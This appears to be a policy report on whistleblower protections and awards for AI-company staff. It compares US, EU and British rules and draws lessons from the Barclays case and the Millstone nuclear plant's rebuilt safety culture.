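In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, publicly asked people who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to tell her office through a confidential online portal. A law firm's summary on Mondaq lists the laws she could use. The most relevant is the RAISE Act, which will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents, but it takes effect only in January 2027. Until then her office can rely on its general powers, a state data security law and a federal anti-hacking law.

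AI workers learned from the appeal exactly where to send a report and that somebody wanted to read it, though it created no new rights. New York law can also protect a worker who reports a danger that is still legal, but the attorney general may be unable to act on such a report because her job is to enforce laws.

### The European Union

Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied an existing law, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, to reports of breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and people who help a whistleblower. Once a whistleblower shows that they reported and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that the harm had another cause.

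The directive also covers acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it. The AI Act leaves fewer dangerous practices legal, because it gives developers of the most powerful general-purpose models a broad duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that ignored a test showing that its model could help with biological weapons might well breach that duty. In California, whether the same conduct was a violation would depend largely on what the developer had promised in its own framework.

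European authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give substantive feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch recommend similar deadlines for US agencies. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful models, opened its own whistleblowing channel in November 2025. Unlike any US measure described here, European law allows whistleblowers to go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

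However, EU protection works through the national laws of member states. An engineer in San Francisco can send a tip to the AI Office, but European law probably would not help her if her American employer fired her in California.

| Measure | Who has protection | Legal dangers they can report | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | Employees | None | Lawsuit for compensation or the job back |
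| California SB 53 | Safety staff; all employees for breaches of SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, for safety staff only | Damages, legal fees, court order |
| Federal bill (not law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Substantial and specific dangers with an inadequate response | Job back, double lost pay, damages |
| New York labour law | Current and former employees, some contractors | Substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Lawsuit for lost pay or the job back |
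| EU directive and AI Act | Staff, contractors, applicants and helpers | Acts that defeat the purpose of EU rules | Compensation under national law |

### Where an award could come from

None of the measures in the table pays whistleblowers for reporting. In California, civil penalties for retaliation go to the person who suffered it, as Ganz and Koch note, but that money compensates for the retaliation and does not reward the report.

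To get an award, an AI insider would have to show that the violation falls under a law written for something else. Legal 500 suggests the False Claims Act, which might apply if a developer used invented test results to sell a model to a federal agency. A stock market listing makes an SEC award more likely and also gives staff some protection. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* points out that Sarbanes-Oxley may cover staff who report securities fraud at a listed company.

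California's AB 2021, a bill introduced in February 2026, would pay whistleblowers 15–33% of the fines or settlements that the state's privacy agency collects because of their tips, according to National Law Review's *The Future of Privacy Enforcement?* (2026). Whistleblowers could report anonymously through a lawyer. They would need a lawyer to receive an award, and this requirement might discourage some weak tips. An engineer could use the scheme to report that her company misused customers' conversations with a chatbot, but not that it skipped a safety test.

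That article, written by lawyers, raises the concern that AB 2021 would protect even people who make baseless reports, and that dismissing them for unrelated reasons would become risky. Any strong protection has this drawback. An AI developer might have to keep someone with access to valuable secrets while a dispute continues.

On 1 October 2026 the US Justice Department's new fraud division ordered the creation of whistleblower incentive programmes for white-collar crime, according to an opinion column on the conservative site Townhall. The column presents AI companies as an obvious target. The programmes would presumably cover fraud by an AI company, but releasing a dangerous model is not fraud unless the company also deceived someone.

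Awards for reporting the smuggling of AI chips are closer to what an international agreement would need. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would offer whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected for export violations. Exporting a restricted chip to a banned buyer without a licence is clearly illegal, and it leaves evidence in invoices, shipping records and the chips themselves. An employee of a distributor or data centre could recognise the violation without judging whether a model was safe. Such reports could help US officials. In November 2026 the Commerce Department placed trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The restrictions followed an investigation that Lau and colleagues say had taken months before it passed to the Justice Department.

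### What an award would be worth to an AI engineer

If California added awards to SB 53 at the SEC's top rate of 30%, an engineer whose report led to the maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, would receive $300,000. She would receive nothing if California also copied the SEC's threshold, which allows awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million.

Whether $300,000 would be enough depends on what she stands to lose. The following figures are assumptions for a hypothetical engineer:

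- Retaliation would cost her $2 million in pay and equity, about what Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI.
- The chance of retaliation is 0.6, close to the rate among Beri and Baker's whistleblowers. Theirs were well-known cases, and many suffered something less costly than a $2 million loss.
- The chance that her tip leads to a sanction is 0.1, whether or not she suffers retaliation.
- She receives 30% of the sanction and has no legal protection.
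- She considers only money, so moral motives, loyalty and friendships do not count.

Her expected loss is 0.6 × $2 million, or $1.2 million. Her expected award is 0.1 × 0.3 × S, where S is the sanction. The two are equal when

S = $1.2 million ÷ 0.03 = $40 million

With SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected award is $30,000, a fortieth of the expected loss. For the two to be equal, the attorney general would have to prove 40 violations, each penalized at the maximum.

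The result changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the others.

| Changed assumption | Sanction needed |
|---|---|
| None | $40 million |
| She has good documents, so the chance of success is 0.5 | $8 million |
| The law restores half of her loss | $20 million |
| The award arrives after five years, and she discounts it by 5% a year | $51 million |
| She has $10 million to lose | $200 million |

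Protection and awards can partly replace each other. A law that reliably restored half of what an insider lost would help her as much as doubling the fine. Better evidence would help even more, so advice on which documents she can lawfully keep may matter more to her than a higher award percentage.

Even with a $40 million sanction, reporting would be very risky. She would receive $12 million if her tip succeeded, but she would have a 54% chance (0.6 × 0.9) of losing $2 million and receiving no award. Most people would want better odds before risking their savings, unless they also had a moral reason to report.

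EU fines could be large enough to fund an award that covers the engineer's expected loss. The AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the ceiling would be $600 million. If the EU paid whistleblowers 30% of the fine, which it does not, the engineer could receive up to $180 million, and her expected award would be $18 million. A fine of one-fifteenth of the ceiling would be enough to cover her expected loss.

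The 3% ceiling reaches $40 million only when a developer's turnover is at least $1.33 billion. A start-up could train a dangerous model long before it earned that much. The maximum fine for a start-up with almost no sales would be €15 million, and under the same assumptions, 30% of that fine would not cover the engineer's expected loss.

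## British banking rules: training, certification and hiring

British financial regulators decided in 2014 not to pay whistleblowers, and instead tried to make speaking up part of the job through rules on training, certification and the vetting of new recruits. The rules grew out of a parliamentary inquiry into banking after the 2008 financial crisis. In its June 2013 report, the inquiry said it was shocked by how many people had ignored misconduct, according to Dechert's *No financial incentives for whistleblowers*.

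Two regulators run the system. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound. Most of the rules took effect in 2016.

### What the rules require

A bank must certify that staff in certain influential jobs are "fit and proper". According to the FCA's *The Certification Regime*, it has to assess them when it appoints them and at least once a year afterwards. The bank itself makes the judgement, considering qualifications, training, competence and personal characteristics. Recent FCA guidance lets it assess staff as part of their annual appraisal and confirm the result by email. Someone who fails may have to retrain, or may lose the role or the job, according to Better Regulation, an information service for financial firms.

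Before a bank gives someone a certified job, it must ask their previous employer for a reference, which the FCA expects within four weeks. If the previous employer found the person unfit, it must disclose this. A dishonest trader therefore can't easily move to another bank and start afresh.

Training comes under a separate set of rules, the FCA's *SYSC 18 Whistleblowing*, which covers insurers and all but the smallest banks. The guidance sets out what different groups should learn:

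- All staff should learn how to report within the firm, what sort of event might justify a report, how the firm might respond, and which charities can help.
- Managers should also learn to recognise a report when they hear one, protect the whistleblower's identity and treat the accused fairly.
- Staff who run the reporting system should learn to judge how serious a report is.

Each firm must also appoint a "whistleblowers' champion", normally a non-executive director (a board member who does not help to run the firm). The champion is responsible for keeping the system independent and effective, but need not handle whistleblowers' reports. The board must receive a report on the system every year, and the firm must tell the FCA whenever it loses a tribunal case over its treatment of a whistleblower.

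When a firm settles with a worker, the agreement must make clear that the worker can still make legally protected disclosures. The firm may not ask workers to declare that they know of nothing to report. A similar rule would have required OpenAI to include this exception in any settlement with a departing employee.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2018) in the Barclays case sets out that staff can report not only breaches of law but also breaches of the firm's own policies and behaviour likely to harm its reputation or finances. Under a similar rule, an AI engineer could report that her company had broken a voluntary safety promise, and the company would have to take reasonable steps to protect her from reprisals.

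### How each rule could affect a report

Training mainly helps people recognise a violation and find the right channel. The FCA's list of training topics for all staff does not include how to report to a regulator, although a separate rule requires the British branches of foreign banks to explain this in the staff handbook. Training that covers only internal channels is little use to someone whose senior managers ordered the violation.

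Certification could make silence risky. An employee who hides a violation may later lose her certificate, and with it her career. Suppose that reporting brings retaliation with probability r and a loss of K, while silence comes to light with probability d and costs her C. If she considers only these risks, she will report when

d × C > r × K

The hypothetical AI engineer in the previous section faced a 0.6 chance of losing $2 million. If losing a certificate would cost her $2 million, the chance of her silence being discovered would have to exceed 60%. If losing it shut her out of the whole industry and cost her $6 million, a chance above 20% would be enough.

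When a secret is well kept, d may be close to zero, so the threat is weakest where a government most needs a report. The threat grows if she thinks a colleague is about to speak up, because she would then have to explain why she had said nothing.

Because the employer controls the certificate, a manager who wants to punish a whistleblower could declare her unfit, and the reference system would pass that judgement to every bank she applied to. The FCA's rules offer some protection, since harming a whistleblower can call the manager's own fitness into question. But the whistleblower would first have to show that her report was the real reason she was declared unfit.

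Employers can use references to screen out people with a record of misconduct, but a clean record does not show that a candidate would report a colleague. The candidate may never have seen anything wrong, or may have seen it and kept quiet. An employer could also use references to avoid people who complain, much like the employer in De Mot and Mungan's model who turns down likely whistleblowers.

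### Evidence on training and professional duties

Training can have lasting effects, though the best studies measure conduct or attitudes, not whether people report violations. Warren, Gaspar and Laufer (2014), in *Is Formal Ethics Training Merely Cosmetic?*, studied bank employees before and after their employer introduced ethics training. Two years after a single session, staff observed less unethical behaviour and had stronger intentions to behave ethically, but other changes at the bank in that time could have contributed.

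A change to an American licensing exam allows a better comparison. In 2010 the exam for investment advisers began to cover less on rules and ethics and more technical material. In *Can Ethics Be Taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) compared advisers with the same employer, in the same place and year, who had passed different versions. Those who took the version with more on rules and ethics were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. They were also more likely to leave employers that were going through a scandal.

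This suggests that what people study for an exam can influence how they behave years later, which is encouraging for anyone designing a test for AI staff. But leaving a bad employer is different from reporting it, and in the survey of US federal employees described earlier, training on how to report was not associated with more reporting.

Some professions go further and make reporting a duty. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, says that engineers must notify their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if their judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property. The international ethics standard for accountants, in force since 2017, sets out how they should respond when they find that a client or employer may have broken the law. They normally raise the matter with management first and then consider whether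 to report it to an authority. If they report it, the standard releases them from their usual duty of confidentiality.

That release may matter as much as the duty. An accountant who goes to an authority can say that the profession's rules allowed it, which may make reporting feel less like betraying the employer. But the release does not override the law, so a country's secrecy rules may still forbid the disclosure.

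The Association for Computing Machinery, an international computing society, also has a code. It tells members to report signs of risks that might cause harm, and says they may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do not act. But people can work in AI without joining the society, and the most a member can lose for ignoring the code is their membership.

### What happened to reporting

The number of whistleblowing reports to the FCA has changed little since before the 2016 rules.

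| Year to March | Reports to the FCA |
|---|---|
| 2015 (before the rules) | 1,340 |
| 2020 | 1,153 |
| 2021 | 1,046 |
| 2022 | 1,041 |
| 2025 | 1,131 |
| 2026 | 1,375 |

The first figure comes from Allen & Overy's *Under fire*, the 2025 figure from Finance Magnates' *FCA Reports 209 Consumer Duty Allegations Among 2,684 Whistleblowing Claims*, and the others from the FCA. The latest total, in the FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026), is 22% higher than the year before but only 3% higher than in 2015. The FCA's *Whistleblowing quarterly data 2026 Q2* (2026) lists another 333 reports received between April and June 2026, which is about the same pace.

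The large increase came earlier, when Britain had neither the new rules nor whistleblower awards. The FCA opened 1,367 whistleblowing cases in 2014, 142% more than its predecessor had in 2012, according to figures quoted in Moore's *Cash incentives for whistleblowers make sense*.

The rules may still have worked. They were meant to improve reporting inside firms, but the FCA's totals exclude internal reports. If managers began to listen, fewer people would need to go to the regulator, so the totals could fall because the rules worked. The totals also cover the whole financial industry, while the training rules apply only to banks and insurers. A publicity campaign, a new web form or a wave of misconduct could also change the number of reports.

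Other British figures are just as hard to interpret. *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports* (Hodge, 2026) describes a large increase in whistleblowers' claims at employment tribunals. Experts could not tell whether the increase came from better protection, worse corporate governance or AI tools that make complaints quicker to prepare.

A better test would be to survey staff before and after the rules took effect, asking whether they had seen a violation and what they did about it. Because the smallest banks are exempt, researchers could also compare staff at banks just above and just below the size limit, if they could survey both groups.

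Of the 1,252 whistleblowing cases the FCA closed in the year to March 2026, 5% led to significant action, such as enforcement or limits on what a firm could do. Another 37% led to lesser steps, such as visits or requests for information, and 53% informed the FCA's work without any direct action. About 68% of the year's whistleblowers gave their contact details, so most trusted the FCA with their identity.

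Early in 2022 the FCA sent a survey to 68 recent whistleblowers, and 21 completed it, according to the FCA's *Whistleblowing qualitative assessment survey 2022* (2023). Thirteen had come to the FCA after their employer ignored an internal complaint. Eight of the nine who knew the outcome of their case were dissatisfied with it. Fifteen of the 21 were unhappy with how the FCA had handled their report, and almost 40% said they were unlikely to report to it again or definitely would not, according to Akin Gump's *The FCA Pledges to Improve Its Whistleblowing Framework* (2023).

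The survey covered only 21 people, so it is a weak guide to whistleblowers in general. It also leaves out everyone whose employer dealt with the problem, so it cannot show how often internal channels fail. But the complaints fit the evidence that people care whether anyone will act on a report. Whistleblowers said that updates lacked substance and did not reveal whether the FCA was investigating. The FCA said this was partly because the law requires it to keep information about firms confidential, and promised to explain more when it closed a case. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty, since much of what it learned would be a trade secret.

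The FCA later reviewed how firms were applying the rules, and the results were mixed. All the firms had appointed a suitably senior and independent champion, according to Mondaq's *What can other sectors learn from the Financial Conduct Authority's recent review*, but some of the annual reports to boards contained little analysis. Most firms needed to improve their training, according to Kemp Little's *FCA reviews firms’ whistleblowing arrangements*.

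The rules gave staff a way to complain about a bad reporting system. In one case, the FCA received several reports that a firm's internal channel was failing and made the firm reform the channel's governance and leadership.

### The Barclays case

The best-known British case concerns Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays. In June 2016 a Barclays board member received an anonymous letter, apparently from a shareholder. It criticised the hiring of a senior banker, a friend and former colleague of Staley's, and raised questions about Staley's own conduct at a previous employer.

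Staley thought the letter was malicious and told the bank's security team to find out who wrote it. The next day senior colleagues advised him to stop, and he did. On 8 July the compliance team told him that the allegations about the recruitment process appeared to be unsubstantiated. He assumed, without checking, that the bank no longer regarded the letter as whistleblowing, and told security to resume the search. According to Personnel Today, Barclays sought help from the US Postal Service.

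In May 2018 the two regulators fined him a total of £642,430, and Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000. Together these came to about 29% of his 2017 pay (£3.88 million, according to Law Gazette). He kept his job. The regulators concluded that he had failed to act with due care but had not lacked integrity. They did not fine the bank, but according to the FCA it had to report every year until the end of 2020 on how it handled whistleblowers, including any attempt to identify an anonymous one. Its whistleblowers' champions had to vouch personally for its whistleblowing system.

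The full whistleblowing rules did not start until September 2016, so the regulators relied on a general duty that applied to Staley personally. Holding him personally responsible is a strength of the British approach, because shareholders would have borne a fine on the company. But an employee thinking of writing an anonymous letter might notice that the chief executive had tried to find out who wrote one and kept his job. The FCA later banned him from senior roles over a separate matter, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025, as the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) records.

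Barclays' policy protected anonymous employees, and its compliance team gave Staley sound advice, but he could still give orders directly to the security team. AI companies also have security teams that hunt for leaks, and OpenAI's team receives reports of misconduct as well. A rule for AI companies would need to give control of reports to people whom executives cannot overrule, and forbid the security team from looking for a whistleblower without those people's consent.

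### Why Britain rejected awards and is reconsidering

The two regulators set out their objections in the FCA and PRA's *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), after visiting US agencies. They argued that:

- awards benefit only the few people whose tips lead to fines, and do nothing to protect the rest;
- there was no evidence that awards had increased the number or quality of reports;
- the schemes are complicated and generate large legal fees;
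- money might encourage malicious reports, tempt people to lure others into crime, and make a witness less credible in court;
- awards could draw reports away from firms' internal channels;
- speaking up was "arguably their regulatory duty" for many staff, and it would be odd to pay people for doing their duty.

The argument about evidence is weaker now. The US securities regulator had made only a handful of awards by then, so the visitors could not have learned much about the long-term effect of awards. Later studies of American fraud cases suggest that awards do expose more fraud. The first objection remains strong. In 2014 fewer than 1% of British whistleblowing cases led to a financial penalty, so an award set as a share of the penalty would rarely have paid anything.

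British policy has since moved towards awards. In November 2025 the tax authority launched a scheme that pays 15–30% of the tax collected because of a tip, if that tax is at least £1.5 million, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Neil Getnick on the UK’s Strengthened Whistleblower Rewards Program*. The competition authority offers up to £250,000 for reports of cartels. The FCA's chief executive has said he is "not in principle opposed" to paying whistleblowers, quoted in Linklaters' *A price on information*.

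In October 2026 the government opened a consultation on awards for people who report economic crime to the Serious Fraud Office (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Whistleblowing*, 2026). The office would pay them a share of the company's penalty once all appeals were over. According to National Law Review's *Whistleblower bounties*, an independent review by the barrister Jonathan Fisher had recommended the scheme and argued that many of the FCA's earlier concerns could be answered. However, Solicitors Journal's *Paying for information* argues that many of the objections still carry weight, especially the one about malicious or speculative reports.

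Awards under the proposal could also conflict with professional duties. Someone with a legal duty to report might not qualify for an award, according to Legal 500's *Long Anticipated Whistleblower Incentive Reforms Subject To Consultation* (2026), and the tax scheme already excludes people whom the law requires to disclose the information. If AI safety testers had a legal duty to report and a country copied these exclusions, the people most likely to see a violation could not receive an award. A government that wanted to use both the duty and the awards would have to write the award rules to include these testers.

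The consultation could affect AI companies more directly. In it, the government asks whether the types of wrongdoing that British law lets workers report are broad enough to include new risks from AI, according to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026). It also asks whether all employers should have a legal duty to run proper whistleblowing procedures, and suggests the FCA's rules as one possible model, according to Macfarlanes' *Government launches most significant review of whistleblowing framework in over 25 years* (2026). Such a duty would cover Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027.

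### What a certificate for AI staff would need

AI companies could adopt the British training rules quickly, but certification would have to be created from scratch. A banker whom one bank finds unfit will struggle to get a job at another. An AI researcher needs no licence, so can't lose one for staying silent about a violation. Reporting may instead hurt a researcher's informal reputation, if companies see people who talk to outsiders as a security risk.

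A short online course with a certificate at the end would not change this. To affect reporting, a certificate would have to include at least the following:

1. **The rules.** Candidates would need to know the laws that apply to their work, any international agreement, and their own company's safety commitments.
2. **Practice at recognising violations.** The test could give candidates raw results from a safety evaluation alongside the company's public summary, and ask whether the summary is misleading. Memorising definitions would be poor preparation for a real case.
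3. **Evidence and channels.** Candidates should know how sure they must be before they report, which documents they may lawfully keep, and who can receive a protected report.
4. **A duty to report.** The certificate should oblige its holder to report serious violations, first internally where that is safe and then to a named authority. It should also release the holder from confidentiality for that purpose, as the accountants' standard does.
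5. **Jobs that require it.** A government could require certified staff to sign the results of dangerous-capability tests, or to approve the largest training runs. Otherwise a company could simply hire people without certificates.
6. **An independent issuer.** A body outside the company should grant and withdraw certificates, hear appeals, and refuse to treat a good-faith report as misconduct.

Having an independent body issue certificates would be the biggest departure from the British system, and probably the most important. If AI companies certified their own staff, they would gain a new way to punish whistleblowers. But the issuer would need legal authority over the companies, and one country's certificate would have little effect on a developer that moved its work abroad. A government that was breaking an agreement could also use its control over licences to threaten the people most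 able to expose it.

### Who could hire people willing to report

An AI company has little reason to look for recruits who would report it to a regulator. Some companies might still do so, because staff who object early can prevent an expensive mistake, but a company planning a violation would avoid such recruits. Hiring is therefore a useful incentive only if someone outside the company has a say in at least a few appointments.

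British regulators already approve appointments to senior posts, including the whistleblowers' champions at banks such as Barclays. An AI regulator could likewise approve the person who runs a developer's reporting channel or leads its safety testing, and require the company to explain any dismissal from these posts. The board could also make these appointments itself, though that would help less if the board supported the violation.

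Outside organisations could place their own evaluators in the company, as METR and Redwood did in OpenAI's 2026 pilot. These evaluators can report a problem without losing their salary or shares, and the outside organisation can choose them for their independence. But a developer that controls access can still censor their findings or keep them away from a secret project. They would need a legal right to enter the company, question staff and report their findings to the regulator.

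## The Millstone nuclear plant: rebuilding a safety culture

In the late 1990s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave outside monitors the right to enter the Millstone nuclear plant in Waterford, Connecticut, question its staff and report what they found. Managers there had punished employees for raising safety concerns. The NRC would not let the company that ran the plant restart any of its three reactors until it had a working plan to handle employees' concerns and protect the people who raised them. The NRC's files describe in unusual detail what the company tried and where it failed.

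### Years of warnings

In 1996 Millstone had more than 2,000 employees and about 1,000 contractors and consultants, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Driving Organizational Change in the Midst of Crisis*. Its owner, Northeast Utilities, had once been an industry leader respected for its engineering. But after spending heavily on the third reactor in the 1980s, the company began to expect competition from cheaper power, and its managers focused on saving money. Engineers complained that nobody listened to their concerns about the plant's design and operation.

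The best-known Millstone employee to raise safety concerns was George Galatis, who objected to how the plant handled spent fuel. His story put Millstone on the cover of Time in March 1996. A partly censored NRC record shows that an employee, whose name is hidden, told a manager in writing that he was not satisfied with the company's response to a concern about spent fuel and might go to the NRC. Later he wrote that a company task force was not addressing the problem. He then took it to the company's concerns programme and to the NRC.

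The company knew it had a problem. Its own studies in 1991, 1995 and January 1996 each found either that employees and managers did not trust each other or that old attitudes persisted. The 1996 study also found that management tended to punish people who raised safety concerns, according to the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996). An NRC review group reached similar conclusions that September and noted that the company had already heard all of them.

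The review group also blamed the NRC. The agency received an average of 42 allegations a year about Millstone (an allegation is a concern brought directly to the regulator). Some of its staff saw allegations as a burden that kept them from more important work, and they under-reacted to claims of retaliation, according to the summary the NRC published (1996). Most of the concerns had little importance for safety, but a few were serious, and a regulator tired of minor complaints can easily miss those.

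### The order of October 1996

By the end of March 1996 all three reactors were shut, one for refuelling and two because of equipment problems. The NRC then demanded proof that each reactor complied with its licence before allowing it to restart. In October it also ordered the company to carry out a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and to pay for an independent organisation to oversee that plan.

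The order said the NRC expects every plant to have a "safety-conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to take a concern to their managers or to the NRC without fearing retaliation. The plant must also review each concern promptly, prioritize it by its importance for safety, resolve it properly, and tell the employee the result in good time. This definition covers two of the obstacles described in the first section, fear of the consequences and doubt that anyone will act.

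The NRC did not explain how to create such an environment, so Northeast Utilities had to work it out. The company had just hired Bruce Kenyon to run its nuclear plants. In his first weeks he asked the senior managers to grade one another, then fired two of the three vice presidents and demoted the third.

### The measures

**The employee concerns programme** let staff report concerns outside their chain of command. Employees thought the original programme existed to make managers look good, and many managers saw it as a legal defence fund for bad employees. The company asked a task force of volunteers to redesign it. A trained interviewer recorded each concern, the team ranked it and proposed a way to resolve it, and an investigator then investigated whether it was true. The team kept the employee's identity confidential even if the employee had not asked for this.

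The number of full-time staff grew from three or four to about 25, according to the NRC's *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (1998). That was about one for every 120 workers at the plant. At the same ratio, an AI company with 5,000 staff would need about 40.

**Training** for supervisors and managers covered the federal rule against retaliation and how to respond to a concern. The company then asked employees to rate their managers from 1 (ineffective) to 8 (extraordinary). The average rose from 4.71 in November 1996 to 5.80 a year later. Managers who scored below 4 had to work on an improvement plan, and the company eventually replaced about 40 managers. Many supervisors had believed that a good supervisor had no problems, so senior managers told supervisors they would judge them by how they responded to problems.

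**An executive review board** checked serious disciplinary action against employees and contractors, from written reprimands to dismissal, before it took effect. The board mainly considered whether the action might be retaliation, or might look enough like it to frighten other employees. Managers later began asking the board for advice before proposing any action.

**Staff surveys** tracked whether people felt able to speak up. A panel of employees surveyed roughly 300 people every quarter and held group discussions where it suspected trouble. The panel reported directly to Kenyon, and the company needed the panel's approval to restart a reactor.

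**The outside monitors** worked for Little Harbor Consultants, which the company proposed and the NRC approved. Monitors could not oversee activities they had previously worked on. They had free access to the site and had to report to the NRC and the company at the same time, so that the company could not edit their findings first. They graded the plant against 12 features of a strong safety culture and made about 111 recommendations in public meetings. By April 1998 the company had responded to all but four, though the monitors were still evaluating 40 of the responses.

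Little Harbor's contract also barred it from working for Northeast Utilities for 12 months after the order ended, so that it would have no reason to soften its reports in the hope of future business. In 1998 Northeast Utilities asked to drop this rule because it wanted to hire Little Harbor for later assessments. The NRC's staff agreed, and several local people wanted the firm to stay. But if a regulator routinely granted such exceptions, its monitors would have a reason to please the companies they monitor.

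### Two bad months in 1997

The staff nearly lost trust in the new system in the summer of 1997. In July, management disciplined 20 people, including an outspoken critic of the plant's performance, over inaccurate training records from two years earlier. An independent investigation found the discipline generally appropriate, but many employees suspected retaliation, and management had not thought to explain its decision in time. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers and gave few details.

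Soon afterwards a contractor's managers dismissed two workers who had said their group was doing inadequate work on an important project. Several layers of Millstone's management approved the dismissals, which Kenyon also supported at first. The director of the employee concerns programme objected immediately, and Kenyon changed his mind. The company offered both workers their jobs back, and the programme's investigation found the dismissals unjustified.

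This reversal probably improved the programme's reputation more than any training course, because employees saw a decision overruled even though the chief executive had backed it. It also changed the mind of Mike Brothers, the vice president in charge of the new work environment, who admitted that he had been "going through the motions" because he did not believe anyone would harass a person who raised a safety concern. These incidents led the company to create the executive review board.

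### Surveys and allegations before and after

The order produced two kinds of evidence about reporting, and both are easy to misread.

In August 1997 Little Harbor told the NRC that 100% of the employees it had interviewed were willing to raise safety concerns. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that this seemed to mean they were willing to tell the company. Travers (1997), who led the NRC's work on Millstone, replied that the figure also included people who might tell the NRC instead. An employee who trusted only the NRC would therefore have counted toward the company's 100%. An AI company that surveys its staff should ask about each reporting channel separately.

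The numbers of reports are more informative, because they show where people went.

| | 1996 | 1997 | January and February 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns reported to the company | 96 | 199 | 47 |
| Allegations to the NRC | 71 | 74 | 10 |
| Share that went to the company | 57% | 73% | 82% |

Reports to the company doubled in 1997, while allegations to the NRC hardly changed. By April 1998 the company had confirmed about 55% of the concerns from each year, so the increase did not come mainly from weaker complaints. However, the company itself decided which concerns were confirmed, and some people may have reported the same problem to both the company and the NRC.

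Millstone still had more allegations in 1997 than any other American nuclear site. The NRC's staff did not treat this as a failure, since managers were urging people to speak up and other recovering plants had shown the same pattern. That is reasonable, but it means almost any number could count as progress, because a rise in reports can be read as more trust in the system and a fall as less to complain about. The growing share of reports that went to the company is better evidence, because fear of managers would make employees less likely to report there.

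Allegations to the NRC about Millstone fell substantially in the second half of 1998, according to NRC's *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1999). Some of the drop may have had causes outside Millstone, since allegations across the industry fell by 24% in fiscal 1998, according to NRC's *Status of Allegation Program*. Two years later, Millstone was not among the 11 reactor sites whose allegations the NRC thought worth a closer look.

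### How the change could work, and who could reverse it

In terms of the earlier inequality, Millstone's new culture probably lowered the social cost of reporting (S), since an engineer is less likely to lose friends over something that colleagues do every week. The review board also lowered the expected loss from retaliation (R). Prompt investigations gave employees reason to believe that someone would act, which seems to have mattered a lot. People who took part in Millstone's recovery said that mistrust often came more from doubt that management would do anything useful than from fear of reprisal. The survey of US federal employees described earlier found something similar.

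Nobody can tell which measure contributed most, because the company introduced them all within about a year while also bringing in new leaders and spending a great deal of money. Little Harbor noted the "extraordinary level of resources" involved.

The threat of staying shut was probably essential. Between 1991 and early 1996 the company received the same diagnosis three times, but it changed little until it could not sell electricity. Repairs and replacement power cost it millions of dollars a day, and its share price fell from $26 to less than $8. The NRC's fine of $2.1 million, a record at the time according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), was about what the company lost in one day of shutdown.

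The shutdown also influenced managers elsewhere. In *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process*, Carroll describes another nuclear plant where a vice president noticed in 1996 that some engineers seemed unwilling to speak in meetings. With Millstone's closure in mind, he ordered a survey of the engineering department, and 88% of its 130 employees replied. Of those, 99% said safety was as much their responsibility as anyone's, but half said senior management made workers uncomfortable about raising concerns. Carroll warns that such answers are hard to interpret alone, so his team used them to start group interviews.

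A safety culture depends on managers, so they can also destroy it. The third reactor restarted in July 1998. Six months later, the NRC's staff recommended ending the outside oversight, though they admitted there was "still some fragility" in the programmes. One commissioner who approved the recommendation said he was relying partly on the company's plans for further independent audits (NRC vote record, 1999). Once the oversight ended, the NRC would have less power to make the company keep its promises.

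The NRC was also slow to punish earlier retaliation. In January 1999 its chairman ordered an independent review of how the agency had handled complaints about dismissals at Millstone in 1996 (NRC, *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered*, 1999). The reviewers found enough evidence that the company had discriminated against three employees in 1993 and 1995, but not enough that the 1996 dismissals were discriminatory (NRC, 1999). The three employees had therefore waited four to six years for a formal finding.

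There is no clear evidence of a full relapse. The Day's *NRC official says 2012 a safe year at Millstone* quoted an NRC official who said allegations about the plant that year were "marginally higher" than the national average. The Day's *Retired Millstone worker alleges safety compromises at Millstone, NRC* reported that a retired employee later accused a new owner, Dominion, of putting profits first and allowing a "cover-up culture". The NRC investigated, but his claim remains an allegation. The employee concerns programme still existed in 2021, when a Dominion manager told The Day that every nuclear plant has one.

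Most plants never faced an order like Millstone's. In 2005, the NRC sent the whole industry guidance on safety-conscious work environments, but it told companies that they did not have to take any specific action or reply.

### Internal reporting in other companies

Millstone is one plant in a heavily regulated industry, but research on ordinary companies also suggests that many internal reports can be a good sign. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied records from a firm that runs reporting systems for hundreds of listed US companies. Companies whose staff used the system one standard deviation more than average had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20% less in settlements.

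The reports may have let managers correct problems before anyone sued. But companies that listen to their staff are probably better run in other ways, so the study does not show that adding a hotline would have the same effect.

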